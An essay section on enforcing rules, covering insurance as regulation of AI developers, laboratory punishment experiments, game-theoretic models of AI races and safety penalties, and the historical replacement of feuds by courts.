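Insurers also check on companies, and they have their own money at stake. An insurer can charge a careless developer more, require certain safeguards or refuse to cover it. Such pressure helped INPO, because the insurer that nuclear operators jointly own considered INPO's ratings when setting premiums.

Insurance can also make companies more careless, since the insurer will pay for their accidents. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when the insurer's supervision outweighs this effect. He expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people who are not the company's customers, because customers already punish a company for products that fail them. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although it did not fund the paper.

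For the $20 billion developer in the earlier example, full cover against a 1% chance of $200 billion in damage would cost at least $2 billion a year if the risk is annual. The developer would not buy it voluntarily, because that is ten times its own expected loss. But if the law required full cover, and the insurer dropped the premium once the risk was gone, the $500 million safeguard would save the developer at least $2 billion a year in premiums. The developer would then have a financial reason to adopt the safeguard, which lawsuits alone would not give it.

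But no insurer could easily promise to pay $200 billion. With cover of $10 billion, removing the risk would save the developer $100 million in premiums and $200 million in its own expected losses, still less than the safeguard costs. The safeguard would pay for itself only if the cover reached $30 billion. Insurance also wouldn't work for something like human extinction, because no one would be left to claim.

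Insurers must also estimate the risk, and they have no history of AI catastrophes to base estimates on. Critics of insurance as regulation cite insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information. Trout therefore thinks a broad requirement to buy insurance would work badly. He prefers one that covers only catastrophic risks, with a single specialised insurer for the few largest developers. Ideally the developers would own it jointly, so that each would pay for the others' carelessness and want to prevent it. He would bar developers from using a "captive", an insurer wholly owned by the company it insures, because it is unlikely to refuse its owner cover.

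## What experiments and models say about central and individual punishment

Developers that jointly owned an insurer would have a financial reason to monitor one another, but each would rather leave it to the others. Economists have studied this reluctance in laboratory experiments, usually with students playing for small sums. Some experiments test peer punishment, in which individuals pay to penalise rule-breakers themselves. Others test pool punishment, in which group members pay in advance for a common authority to penalise them.

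### The public-goods game

Four players each receive 20 tokens, which they can keep or put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each player, whoever contributed it. A contributed token therefore earns the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.4 to the contributor.

If everyone contributes everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player ends up with 32. If one player keeps all 20 while the others contribute everything, that player ends up with 20 plus 0.4 times 60, or 44, and the others end up with 24 each. Withholding gains that player 12 tokens, much as skipping safeguards gained a developer 4 in the earlier example. If everyone withholds, each player ends up with the original 20.

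Now suppose that players can punish one another after seeing what each contributed, and that each token spent on punishment takes three from its target. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* treats this ratio as standard. To deter someone who would gain 12 tokens, the others must threaten to take more than 12, and carrying out that threat would cost them more than 4.

A player can still gain by punishing if the group stays together. Suppose a punisher spends 5, and the free-rider contributes in the next round. The other three players, including the punisher, then each earn 8 more. The punisher's net gain is 3, while the two who spent nothing gain the full 8, so everyone would prefer that another player do the punishing. This is the second-order free-rider problem, in which people who follow a rule leave others to pay for enforcing it. A developer that spent money exposing a rival's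 unsafe release would face the same problem, because every other careful developer would benefit without spending anything.

### Punishment by fellow players

A purely selfish player would never punish a stranger, since punishment can't recover the money already lost and the stranger's future good behaviour benefits someone else. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) tested whether real people behave this way. They had 112 students play the four-player game for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some groups stayed together, while others changed every round. Each punishment point reduced the target's income for that round by a tenth, and the punisher paid on a rising scale, from 1 token for one point to 30 for ten.

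| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Changing groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Players punished others even in the last rounds, when nobody could profit later from doing so, and potential free-riders seem to have expected it. In the groups that stayed together, a player who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about two-thirds of the round's income. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger, which makes a threat believable when calculation would not. A company's directors may be less willing to spend shareholders' money out of anger.

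The experiment also protected punishers from targeted revenge, because players learned how much punishment they had received but not who had sent it. In *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), players saw who had punished them after each round of punishment and could pay to punish back.

In Nikiforakis's experiment, players whose groups changed every round retaliated against a quarter of the 136 punishments, and more than half of the retaliations were as severe as the original punishment. By the last round, contributions averaged 3.1 tokens, compared with 9.3 in a separate session in which nobody could retaliate. Nikiforakis reports that punishment with retaliation raised average contributions over all ten rounds only from 3.59 to 3.77 tokens. But his figures for the three sessions average about 5.0, so the gain may have been larger than he reports.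 Each session had only 12 players, and one session included four people who never contributed anything.

*Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) reports that when players could retaliate against those who punished them, cooperative players became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they would have with no punishment at all. Much of the damage therefore comes from the threat of retaliation, which deters people from enforcing the rule.

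Other experiments suggest this is not inevitable. Andrighetto et al. gave players fixed identities and found that contributions and earnings rose when they could communicate, whether or not they could retaliate. Frontier developers are more like these players than like anonymous strangers, since there are few of them and their executives know one another. But antitrust law limits what they can safely agree on, and a large company can retaliate by suing, lobbying or hiring away a rival's staff.

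### Paying for a police force in advance

In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) compared peer and pool punishment in groups of five. In each round, a player could sit out and receive a guaranteed €0.40, or join and choose whether to contribute €0.50. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 3.1 and divided the total among everyone who joined.

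Peer punishers waited to see who free-rode, then paid €0.50 per free-rider to take €1.00 from each. Pool punishers paid a €0.50 tax before they knew whether there would be any free-riders. The tax had no effect if there were none; otherwise, each free-rider lost €1.00 for every player who had paid it. The experimenters called this scheme the "police".

At first, players who contributed to the project could leave enforcement to others without penalty, and few used either system. After ten rounds, the experimenters extended the punishment to people who contributed but did not help to punish. In the last ten rounds, a majority of players paid for the police 87.5% of the time, and peer punishment almost disappeared. This happened because a player who refused to pay the tax when the other four paid it saved €0.50 but lost €4.00.

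The police kept order, but they were expensive. Five players who all contributed would each earn €1.05 a round without paying for enforcement, but only €0.55 if they all paid the tax. In groups that had only the police option, average earnings were about €0.51, not much more than the €0.40 for sitting out. The group would have done better to abandon the police and rely on peer punishment, but any player who stopped paying alone would have been worse off. Traulsen and colleagues chose these costs to see whether players would settle on the stable system or the efficient one, so the experiment does not show that real regulators waste half the benefits of cooperation.

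A tax-funded regulator avoids second-order free-riding in the same way, because companies cannot legally refuse to pay tax, whereas they can refuse to pay voluntary dues to an industry body. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, note that voluntary pool punishment rarely got started in earlier models with very large populations. In their own model, it gets started with the help of a fund that rewards contributors, including those who pay into the punishment pool, and the rewards can later fade away. For AI, a compulsory levy like the one suggested for paying verifiers would be simpler.

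### What players choose when they can vote or leave

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let 84 players choose between a group with sanctions and one without, and switch during the game. Sanctions were unpopular at first, but players increasingly moved to the group that had them.

This result may not carry over to developers choosing where to base themselves. In the laboratory, a player who left the group with sanctions also lost the benefits of its members' contributions. A developer that moves to a country with weak rules can still sell to customers elsewhere and benefit from its rivals' precautions. It gains less by moving if a law applies to every model sold in a market, as the EU's largely does.

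In *State or Nature*, Kamei, Putterman and Tyran (2014) asked groups of five to vote between peer punishment and formal fines. Groups that chose fines then voted on what to fine and at what rate. Each player again had 20 points, and keeping a point instead of contributing it gained the player 0.6 points, so only two of the possible fines per point kept, 0.8 and 1.2, were high enough to deter a selfish player. Most groups that fined free-riders chose 1.2.

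The groups' choice depended mainly on the fixed cost of having a system of fines. Fines won 75 of 87 votes when there was no fixed cost, but only 27 of 96 when each player had to pay 5 points a round to keep the system running.

Standard theory predicts that voters would choose fines in both cases. Selfish players would earn 20 points each without effective sanctions, whereas full contributions would earn them 40, or 35 after the fixed cost of fines. But voters could also expect peer punishment to work, and it worked better with practice. Average earnings rose from 31.1 points in a group's first phase of peer punishment to 36.6 in its last, more than the 35 they could have earned under costly fines even with perfect compliance.

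The fixed cost was a quarter of the 20 points each player could gain from cooperation. An AI regulator's cost should be weighed against the harm it could prevent. In the earlier example, a safeguard removed $2 billion of expected damage from one release. If an office costing $100 million a year secured that safeguard, its annual cost would be 5% of the benefit. A small office supervising a few dangerous models could be well worth having even if the same arrangement would be wasteful for ordinary software.

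Voting also protected groups from their most mistaken members, as joint decisions do in cases of the unilateralist's curse. About 13% of individual votes were for fining people who contributed, but the majority usually outvoted them, so only about 2% of group decisions imposed such fines. Under peer punishment, nobody could outvote a player who wanted to penalise a generous one, although less than 8% of the punishment went to players who had contributed more than their group's median.

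Peer punishment looked better partly because groups had chosen it. When a computer imposed peer punishment, contributions were on average more than 6 points lower than in groups that had voted for it, though the difference was only marginally significant. The groups that voted for it may have been more cooperative to begin with. The formal system was also better than any real regulator, since it caught every violation and made no mistakes.

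Kamei and colleagues also tested whether fear of revenge would make peer punishment less effective. They gave players permanent identities and showed them who had punished whom, and cooperation did not fall. Some of the difference from Nikiforakis's results may arise because Kamei's players had to wait for the next ordinary chance to punish, while Nikiforakis gave players a separate opportunity to retaliate immediately.

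### One judge, many enforcers

The laboratory games mostly don't separate judging from punishing, but a group could share a judge without sharing a police force. *What is Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) models such a group, in which many individuals deter wrongdoing by refusing to deal with the wrongdoer.

An example with invented numbers shows what the judge adds. Suppose a developer gains 4 by releasing a model without safeguards, and each of its five large customers brings it a profit of 1.5. The developer still gains from the release if one or two customers leave, but losing three costs it 4.5, which is enough to deter it. However, changing supplier costs each customer 0.5, and a customer that leaves alone pays this without deterring the release.

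The customers also need to agree on what counts as wrong. If one objects to weak cybersecurity and another to poor privacy, the developer may never lose three at once. A public body that declares a particular release wrongful tells all the customers when to act and lets each know that the others have heard the same thing. Hadfield and Weingast use this need for coordination to explain why legal systems tend to have general rules, open proceedings and a single recognised source of judgments. If two bodies reached opposite conclusions about the same release, the customers would be as divided as before.

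They make the stronger claim in other work that, in Econlib's summary, governments cannot sustain the rule of law without a good deal of private enforcement. The weaker claim is more useful for AI. It is also harder for a developer to retaliate when many businesses act on one public judgment, because it has to retaliate against all of them rather than one accuser.

Worried customers contacted Anthropic after the Pentagon's ban, which shows how strongly businesses can react to an official label, although some presumably feared for their own government work. A body that only classifies conduct can therefore do great damage if it makes a mistake, so a developer should be able to appeal before its customers leave.

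Customers may like what a violation gives them, which is a harder problem for Hadfield and Weingast's approach. In the two-developer example, customers rewarded the careless company for reaching the market first. The victims of an AI-assisted attack may not be customers, in which case they have no business to withdraw. Decentralised punishment probably works better against a developer whose model leaks its users' data than against one whose model endangers strangers.

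### When penalties help in a model of an AI race

More cooperation always makes the group richer in the public-goods game, but safety precautions in an AI race can also delay useful technology. The Anh Han and colleagues have built a series of models to work out when penalties are worth that delay, starting with *To regulate or not* (2019).

In the basic model, two teams race to develop AI for some field, and in each round they choose whether to follow safety precautions. A team that ignores them develops faster. Both teams earn something along the way, and the first to finish gets a large prize. An unsafe team may suffer a disaster that wipes out its winnings, and others may also catch it in any round. The two teams belong to a larger population in which teams copy successful strategies.

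A simplified case, where the prize is so large that nothing else matters, illustrates the central result. Suppose an unsafe team works one and a half times as fast as a careful one, and a lone careful team would earn an average of 2 per round. Two careful teams split that, averaging 1 each. An unsafe team that beats a careful one wins the whole prize in two-thirds of the time, so it averages 3 per round. Two unsafe teams average 1.5 each. If the risk of disaster is *r*, an unsafe team keeps its winnings with probability 1 − *r*.

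| Team's average payoff per round | Rival is careful | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Team is careful** | 1 | 0 |
| **Team is unsafe** | 3 × (1 − *r*) | 1.5 × (1 − *r*) |

Two careful teams earn 1 each, and two unsafe teams earn 1.5 × (1 − *r*) each, where *r* is the risk. The careful pair therefore does better if the risk is above 33%. But if half the teams in the population are careful, a careful team averages 0.5 and an unsafe one averages 2.25 × (1 − *r*). Careful teams then earn more, and carefulness spreads, only if the risk is above 78%.

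When the risk is between 33% and 78%, the teams would all be better off being careful, but unsafe development takes over. According to *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), this is the range that needs regulation. At a risk of 50%, for example, two unsafe teams average 0.75 each, compared with 1 if both are careful. A penalty of more than 0.75 per round would make being careful the better choice whatever the rival did, and both teams would gain.

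When the risk of disaster is above 78%, fear of it is enough to make teams careful. Below 33%, teams gain more from speed than they lose from the risk. At 20%, two unsafe teams have an average payoff of 1.2 each, so a penalty that forced them to be careful would lower each team's payoff by 0.2. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports the same pattern in the full models. Punishing all unsafe development reduces it where it is harmful, but also suppresses beneficial innovation where the risk is low.

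The choice of penalty also depends on the size of the prize. A team close to winning a huge prize has little reason to care about losing one round's income. To deter it, a regulator would have to take away part of the prize or slow the team enough that it loses its lead, which the regulator could do by halting a training run.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) adds the option of agreeing to be safe before the race begins. Only teams that make the agreement and then break it face punishment. The paper examines two forms of punishment. In one, the punisher gives up 0.3 to take 1 from the violator, and in the other it gives up 1 to take 1. According to the 2022 summary, tying penalties to commitments greatly reduces unsafe behaviour in the middle region without suppressing innovation when risk is low. Two teams that would both gain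 from going faster can decline to make the agreement.

Like the model, California's SB 53 ties penalties to a developer's own promises. It would resemble the model more closely if developers had to promise real precautions and keep that promise until the race was over.

The warning about over-regulation also depends on who suffers in a disaster. In the basic model, the unsafe team loses its own winnings and nobody else is hurt, so unsafe development can look beneficial even at a 20% risk of disaster, which would be intolerable if the disaster killed large numbers of people. If the model included harm to the public, penalties could become worthwhile at a risk far below 33%.

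Regulators would also need to know the risk. Experts could easily disagree about whether it was 20% or 50%, and in the simplified example the same penalty does harm at one of those levels and good at the other. The models assume that every team has the same risk and that precautions remove it completely, though no frontier developer can promise that precautions will do so.

These models probably differ most from the AI industry in the number of players. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* models a population in which any team can meet any other and strategies spread by imitation. That may fairly describe hundreds of start-ups, but there are only about five to ten frontier developers. With so few, one unusual chief executive could change the outcome, and a decisive race might happen only once, leaving no time to learn from a failed strategy.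 The companies can also plan several moves ahead, merge, or lobby to change the penalties, which the teams in the basic model cannot do.

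## How courts replaced feuds

Players in laboratory experiments often cooperate less when they fear retaliation, yet whole societies relied on retaliation for centuries to keep order. In a feud, a wronged family or lord took revenge or demanded compensation without going to court. Feuding mostly died out because states took over the settling of disputes from private parties, a process called consolidation. This usually took hundreds of years, and historians disagree about how much safer it made people.

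### The rules of a feud

Feuding families usually followed rules about who could take revenge, on whom and when. After a killing, the victim's relatives had a duty to take revenge, and they could often attack the killer's relatives as well as the killer. This was hard on innocent relatives, but it gave every family a reason to restrain its own hotheads.

Some rules created safe places, such as the six cities of refuge in ancient Hebrew law, where a victim's relatives could not harm an accidental killer. Delaying revenge gave the relatives time to calm down and other people a chance to find out what had happened.

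Families could also accept money instead of taking revenge. In early English and Germanic law, the payment for a death was called the wergild, or "man-price". King Æthelberht of Kent issued a list of prices in about 600, with 100 shillings for an ordinary free man's life, 50 for an eye and 20 for a thumb. Fixed prices probably made it easier for families to settle without losing face, because they didn't have to haggle over the amount.

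Mediators arranged many of these payments. Among the Nuer of southern Sudan, whom the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard studied in the 1930s, a killer took shelter with a "leopard-skin chief". The chief was a ritual specialist who could negotiate a payment of about 40 cattle but had no authority to command anyone. Max Gluckman, another anthropologist, explained in *The Peace in the Feud* (1955) why the two sides tended to listen. People married outside their own group, so many had in-laws among the enemy. They had a lot to lose from a long feud and pressed both sides to settle.

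Gluckman's explanation also suggests where feuds would go badly. If two groups lived far apart and rarely intermarried, few people had a reason to make peace. A family with few fighting men was also at a disadvantage, since it could not back its demand for compensation with a believable threat.

### Iceland: courts without a police force

Settlers from Norway and the British Isles began moving to Iceland around 870, and by 930 they had an annual assembly, the Althing, but no king. By the 960s the island had four Quarter Courts, each with 36 judges whom the chieftains appointed. At least 31 judges had to agree, or the case deadlocked. Around 1005 the Althing added a Fifth Court, which heard appeals and decided by simple majority.

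The winner of a case had to carry out the judgment, with help from relatives and a chieftain, because no official did. The heaviest sentence was full outlawry, which made it legal for anyone to kill the guilty man and illegal to feed or shelter him. A victim too weak to pursue a claim could transfer it to someone stronger. The economist David Friedman, in *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law* (1979), considers this one of the system's great strengths, because a poor man's claim was worth something to a powerful neighbour. Transfer would have helped less if the wrongdoer was so powerful that nobody wanted the claim.

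Iceland had no ruler to reform the system, and the change came from outside. Chieftaincies were a kind of property, and by about 1220 a handful of families controlled most of them. Farmers had been able to leave a bad chieftain for another, but now there was often no other chieftain nearby. The great families fought one another for four decades, while King Hákon IV of Norway recruited some of their leaders. Between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders agreed to accept the Norwegian king and pay him tax. New law codes in 1271 and 1281 treated killing as an offence against the king as well as the victim's family.

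The courts had lasted more than 300 years without an executive, longer than most modern constitutions have lasted. Even after the king took over, blood feuds continued on the island until the 16th century.

Private enforcement had depended on many chieftains of roughly equal strength, and nothing in the law stopped a few of them from absorbing the rest. Friedman thinks the damage was limited. He estimates that the rate of violent death during the final civil war was about the same as the American murder rate of the 1970s. His figure relies on medieval narratives, which cover battles between great men more fully than quarrels among farmhands, so the true rate could be higher. In *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order*, Gogłoza accepts that Icelanders made law, judged cases and enforced verdicts privately, but criticises modern anarchists who treat the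 island as a historical model.

### England: from man-price to royal justice

Local assemblies of free men judged disputes in early England, and the victim's family enforced the result. If the killer's side did not pay the wergild, the family could take revenge.

Kings restricted revenge before they tried to end it. In about 890, King Alfred required a man to ask for justice before fighting an enemy he knew was at home. If he was strong enough, he could surround the house for seven days but not attack. If the enemy then gave up his weapons, the besieger had to keep him unharmed for 30 days while his relatives heard the news and raised money for compensation. A man too weak for a siege could ask the king's local official for help.

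King Edmund, who reigned from 939 to 946, narrowed who could lawfully be killed in a feud. A killer would bear the feud alone unless his relatives chose to help him pay compensation within a year. If they disowned him and gave him no food or shelter, anyone who took revenge on them became the king's enemy and lost all his property.

Henry II replaced more of the feud system in 1166 with the Assize of Clarendon. It required twelve men from each district to name the people they suspected of murder, robbery or theft, whether or not a victim complained. Sheriffs made the arrests, and royal judges travelled from county to county to try the cases, which made killings a matter for the crown. Royal courts came to distinguish culpable homicide, which carried the death penalty, from killings that the king could pardon or a jury could excuse.

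Henry's assize came about 220 years after Edmund's limits on feuds, and private enforcement survived in the courts for much longer. A victim's relative could still bring a private prosecution, called an appeal, and the accused could demand to fight the accuser. Parliament abolished this procedure in 1819, after a man accused of murder unexpectedly claimed the right to trial by battle.

Royal justice was slow and not very generous to victims' families. Judges came to London in 1278 to examine all recent killings, 25 years after the previous visit. The crown also took a convicted killer's goods, whereas under the old system the victim's family would have received the wergild. A family that needed money might still prefer to settle quietly.

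### The Holy Roman Empire: four centuries of temporary peace

The medieval Holy Roman Empire, which covered most of central Europe, had many courts, but few could make a powerful lord obey. Lords, cities and sometimes peasants therefore enforced their own claims by feud. In what is now Switzerland, people without soldiers could hire a minor noble to fight for them. Feuding parties typically burned villages and stole cattle, so their opponents' peasants often suffered most.

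Emperors first tried to suspend feuding by agreement. In 1103 Henry IV and the leading princes swore to keep the peace for four years. Frederick Barbarossa proclaimed a peace for the whole empire in 1152, and from 1186 anyone starting a feud had to send the enemy a letter three days in advance. In 1235 Frederick II required people to take their complaint to a judge first and allowed them to fight only if they failed to get justice. Regional alliances of towns and princes swore similar peaces over the next two centuries, and some also set up courts to deal with violations.

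In 1495, at an assembly in Worms, Maximilian I and the princes banned feuds permanently. The same assembly created the Imperial Chamber Court, where people could sue instead of fighting. Five years later the empire made groups of territories responsible for enforcing the ban in their own regions. Princes and cities helped run both the court and these regional groups, which may have made them less suspicious than if the emperor had controlled everything.

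The permanent ban on feuds in 1495 came 392 years after the first imperial peace, and it took generations to work. The knight Götz von Berlichingen became famous for feuds he fought after the ban. In 1506, after Prague's councillors executed a nobleman for killing a rival, the nobleman's brother declared a feud against the entire city. Wilhelm von Grumbach, often described as the last great feuding knight, was executed in 1567.

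The Chamber Court had no army and was always short of money. The Swiss cantons refused to recognise it, and blood revenge persisted in parts of Switzerland into the 18th century. The court was also slow. Goethe, who spent a few months there as a young lawyer in 1772, later wrote that 20,000 cases had piled up and the judges could finish only 60 a year. At that rate, clearing the backlog would have taken 333 years, even with no new cases. Goethe may have exaggerated, but a court with anything like that backlog was a poor substitute for feuding.

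### Japan: registering for revenge

The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from 1603, shared power with more than 200 lords. Each lord's officials judged crimes in his own domain, and a killer could escape them by crossing the border. According to Confucian teaching, a son must not live under the same heaven as his father's killer.

The authorities handled this conflict by letting relatives do the enforcing under official control. A samurai who wanted to avenge his father asked his lord for permission. If the hunt was likely to lead outside the domain, the lord informed the shogun's officials in Edo, now Tokyo, who entered the avenger's name in a register. After the killing, local officials checked the register, and an avenger whose name was missing risked punishment as a murderer.

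The rules also kept revenge from spreading. A younger relative could avenge an older one, such as a father or elder brother, but a father could not avenge his son. An authorised killing was supposed to end the matter, so the family of the man killed in revenge could not retaliate.

The Meiji government, which overthrew the shogunate in 1868, abolished the domains in 1871 and began building national courts. In February 1873, only five years after taking power, it banned revenge killing, arguing that punishing murderers was the state's job. The ban ended a licence system that had lasted for much of the 270 years since Tokugawa rule began.

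The licence worked badly when the state had caused the grievance. In 1701 the shogun ordered a lord named Asano to kill himself for attacking a court official named Kira. Asano's former samurai, the forty-seven ronin, killed Kira in 1703 without registering, since they could hardly have asked the shogunate for permission to overturn its own sentence. The government ordered them to kill themselves too, but the public loved them. Avengers who did get a licence might search for years at their own expense.

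Public sympathy for revenge outlasted the ban as well. In 1880 Usui Rokurō killed the man who had murdered his parents twelve years earlier. A court sentenced him to life imprisonment, but he was free after about ten years.

### From limits to licences to a ban

Rulers in the Holy Roman Empire and Japan followed the same broad sequence. They first restricted private enforcement, then made people follow an official procedure before using it, and finally banned it when a court could take its place. In England the first two steps overlapped, because Alfred's rule about asking for justice came before Edmund's limits on who could be a target. Iceland doesn't fit the sequence, because it had courts from early on but nobody to license or forbid revenge until a foreign king took over.

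The middle step, licensing feuds, makes sense for a weak ruler. Someone whose father has just been murdered will probably ignore a ban if the state offers no alternative. Licensing costs little to administer, and it lets officials see who is fighting whom and refuse the worst cases. It also gets people used to the idea that violence needs permission.

The quality of what replaced feuds may explain why the last step took much longer in Germany than in Japan. The empire banned feuds on the same day it promised a court, before anyone knew whether the court would work. Japan's government banned revenge after it had gained the power to pursue a killer across the country. With only two clear cases, other explanations are possible, including the much greater military strength of a 19th-century state.

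States also licensed self-help at sea. A medieval merchant whose cargo was stolen by foreigners was supposed to seek compensation from their ruler first. If that failed, his own ruler could grant him a letter of marque, which let him seize goods from the foreigners' countrymen until he had recovered his loss. The people whose goods he seized might have had nothing to do with the robbery, like a killer's cousins in a feud.

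Letters of marque later became a cheap way to wage war. Governments used them to authorise private warships to capture enemy merchant ships. Captains usually had to post a bond for good behaviour, and a prize court decided whether each capture was lawful before the crew could sell the ship and cargo. But when peace came, some of these sailors turned to piracy.

Most major powers gave up privateering in the Paris Declaration of 1856, when their navies could already do the privateers' work. The United States refused to sign. It had a small navy, and it wanted the treaty to protect all private property at sea from naval ships as well as privateers. Its constitution still lets Congress license privateers by granting letters of marque. States seem to give up licensing private force more readily when their own forces can replace it.

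### What homicide records can show

If courts made people safer than feuds did, killings should have become rarer as courts took over. The best-known test is *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*, in which Eisner (2003) compared about 390 early homicide estimates from more than 90 publications with modern national statistics.

The London visit of 1278 shows how historians make such an estimate. The judges recorded 145 killings over 25 years, or about six a year. If London had around 40,000 people, the annual rate was about 15 per 100,000.

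Eisner's estimates of the homicide rate, averaged across Europe, are 32 per 100,000 people in the 13th and 14th centuries, 41 in the 15th, 19 in the 16th, 11 in the 17th, 3.2 in the 18th and 1.4 in the 20th. The decline began at different times in different regions.

| Killings per 100,000 people a year | England | Scandinavia | Germany and Switzerland | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13th–14th centuries | 23 | – | 37 | 56* |
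| 15th century | – | 46 | 16 | 73* |
| 16th century | 7 | 21 | 11 | 47 |
| 1600–1649 | 6 | 24 | 11 | 32* |
| 1700–1749 | 2 | 3 | 7* | 12* |
| 1800–1824 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| 1900–1924 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 | 3.9 |

*Fewer than five estimates.

These figures don't fit the history of the courts well. The English figures begin after Henry II's reforms, because royal courts produced the records, so they cannot show whether his judges reduced killing. A century or more after he sent royal judges around the country, England's homicide rate was still 23. In Germany and Switzerland, the largest fall came before the ban of 1495, and Eisner thinks it mostly reflects a change in the sources, from lists of banished suspects to records of trials. After the ban, the estimate stayed at 11 from the 16th century into the 17th.

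Better medicine explains some of the long decline. In New York in the mid-19th century, about half of homicide victims survived more than a day, and modern doctors could save most people who live that long. If the same was true in the Middle Ages, modern medicine would have cut the early rate of 32 to about 16, which is still eleven times the 20th-century average.

The more serious objection is to the numbers themselves. In *Hard numbers?*, Schwerhoff, Seebröker and colleagues (2021) re-examined the studies behind Eisner's database and found that researchers tended to treat low figures as incomplete and keep the high ones. Oxford's famous rate of 110 comes from four years in a town of about 6,000 people, after a historian left out two quieter years. Eisner gives medieval Nuremberg a rate of 20, but Schwerhoff and colleagues get an average of 7.5 over 80 years by including years in which the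 records list other crimes but no killings.

Population estimates cause just as much trouble. A newer estimate of Hertfordshire's population reduces its early 17th-century homicide rate from 17.4 to 3.6. That correction is nearly fivefold, much larger than the errors of 50 or 60% that Eisner argued hardly matter when the decline is at least tenfold. England also has no usable records from about 1350 to 1559, when much of its decline seems to have happened. In Cologne, which kept a register of violent deaths, the rate was 10.7 around 1475 and still 8 in the early 18th century.

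Schwerhoff and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet proved a long-term decline. That seems a little too strong. Even their lower figure for Nuremberg is five times the 20th-century average, and it would still be more than twice as high if halved to allow for modern medicine. But a fall of that size would be far smaller than Eisner's averages suggest, and the records are too poor to date it precisely, which makes it hard to credit the courts.

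Our World in Data's *Homicide rates across Western Europe* (2026) still presents a later version of Eisner's series, with a warning that the older data are often fragmented. According to the University of Cambridge page for his project, the details and causes of the trend remain controversial.

### Why killing may have declined

The sociologist Norbert Elias offered the explanation that historians of crime discuss most. In his account, kings took control of violence and turned warlike nobles into courtiers, while trade made people depend on more strangers. Losing one's temper became a disadvantage, and over generations people learned to control themselves. Eisner finds some support for this in the especially fast fall in killings by the upper classes.

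Courts also became less forgiving. In late 14th-century Zurich, a butcher named Welti Oechen stabbed to death another butcher who had called his family villains. The judges ruled it an "honourable manslaughter", and Oechen paid the victim's family and went on living respectably. By about 1530 the city had stopped accepting honour as an excuse. During the 16th and 17th centuries, judges across much of continental Europe took killings out of families' hands and began to punish the killer instead of reconciling the two sides.

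Harsh or plentiful policing does not seem to have been enough. Some Italian cities had one policeman for every 145 to 800 inhabitants and remained very violent. England had a small bureaucracy and few soldiers, and killings there fell early. They also fell in the Low Countries, where no strong central state emerged. In New England, one historian found that the decline after 1630 coincided with growing solidarity among the colonists, not with stronger courts. (The solidarity was partly racial and religious, and directed against Native Americans and Catholics.)

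Eisner therefore suspects that trust in the state mattered more than its ability to use force. People who believe a court will treat them fairly have less need to defend their reputation with violence. This is plausible, but the historical evidence is indirect because no surveys measured medieval villagers' trust in judges.

### An experiment on trust in Pakistan

Many villagers in Pakistan's Punjab province take disputes to a panchayat, a group of elders and other influential local people who rule by custom, outside the official legal system. State courts are slow and unpopular. Acemoglu, Cheema and colleagues (2020), in *Trust in State and Nonstate Actors*, tested whether good news about the courts would change villagers' minds. Their tables cover about 3,850 people over two rounds, according to their supplement.

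The researchers first asked participants which forum they expected to use and had them play two games. In one game, participants divided a sum between themselves and a fund that helped others use the state courts, then divided a separate sum between themselves and a similar fund for panchayats. In the other, they invested in a complainant's case, and their return depended on how effective the forum was. They could earn up to 550 rupees, about one and a half times an average day's income. They then heard a true media report that delays in state courts had fallen, answered the questions again and replayed the games.

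After the news, people gave about 15% more to the state courts in the games and said they were more likely to use them. They also gave about 10% less to panchayats and trusted them less, although the news had not mentioned them. The researchers favour the explanation that people who expect to use an institution persuade themselves to like it and come to like the alternative less. Alternatively, villagers may already have assumed that when one forum is good, the other is bad.

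The researchers checked that participants were not just being polite. Some heard a favourable opinion about the courts that contained no facts, and it did not change how they played. The results also held when the game was anonymous. When the researchers replaced panchayats with sports clubs, good news about the courts did not hurt the clubs, so people were not just marking down whatever they compared with the courts. The effect was stronger when people found the source of the news more credible.

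The experiment measured intentions and small payments, not how many people later filed lawsuits. Its result still suggests that a state can draw people away from informal justice without banning it, provided the courts improve and people believe they have. People can also turn away from state courts. In 2009 Taliban fighters took over parts of north-western Pakistan and set up their own courts, with some support from people fed up with the official ones. After the army regained control, the government created sharia courts in the region as part of the settlement.

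### Whether feuds kept the peace

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people without a common power to keep them in awe live in a state of war. Even reasonable people would attack first, because they could not be sure that others would leave them alone. The sociologist Max Weber defined a state in a 1919 lecture as a community that successfully claims the monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory.

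Weber's state monopoly on legitimate force allows private force if the state authorises it. A registered avenger in Tokugawa Japan did not break the monopoly, and neither did a privateer with a valid letter of marque. A German lord in 1300 is a harder case, because he believed he had a right to feud without the emperor's permission.

Some historians reject Hobbes's picture of life before the state. Otto Brunner argued in *Land and Lordship* (1939) that the German feud was a lawful way to pursue a claim, with its own procedure, and that calling it anarchy projects a modern idea of the state onto the Middle Ages. In *Bloodtaking and Peacemaking* (1990), William Ian Miller described Icelanders keeping careful count of injuries and bringing in neighbours to arrange settlements. On this view, the threat of revenge did roughly what a police force does now.

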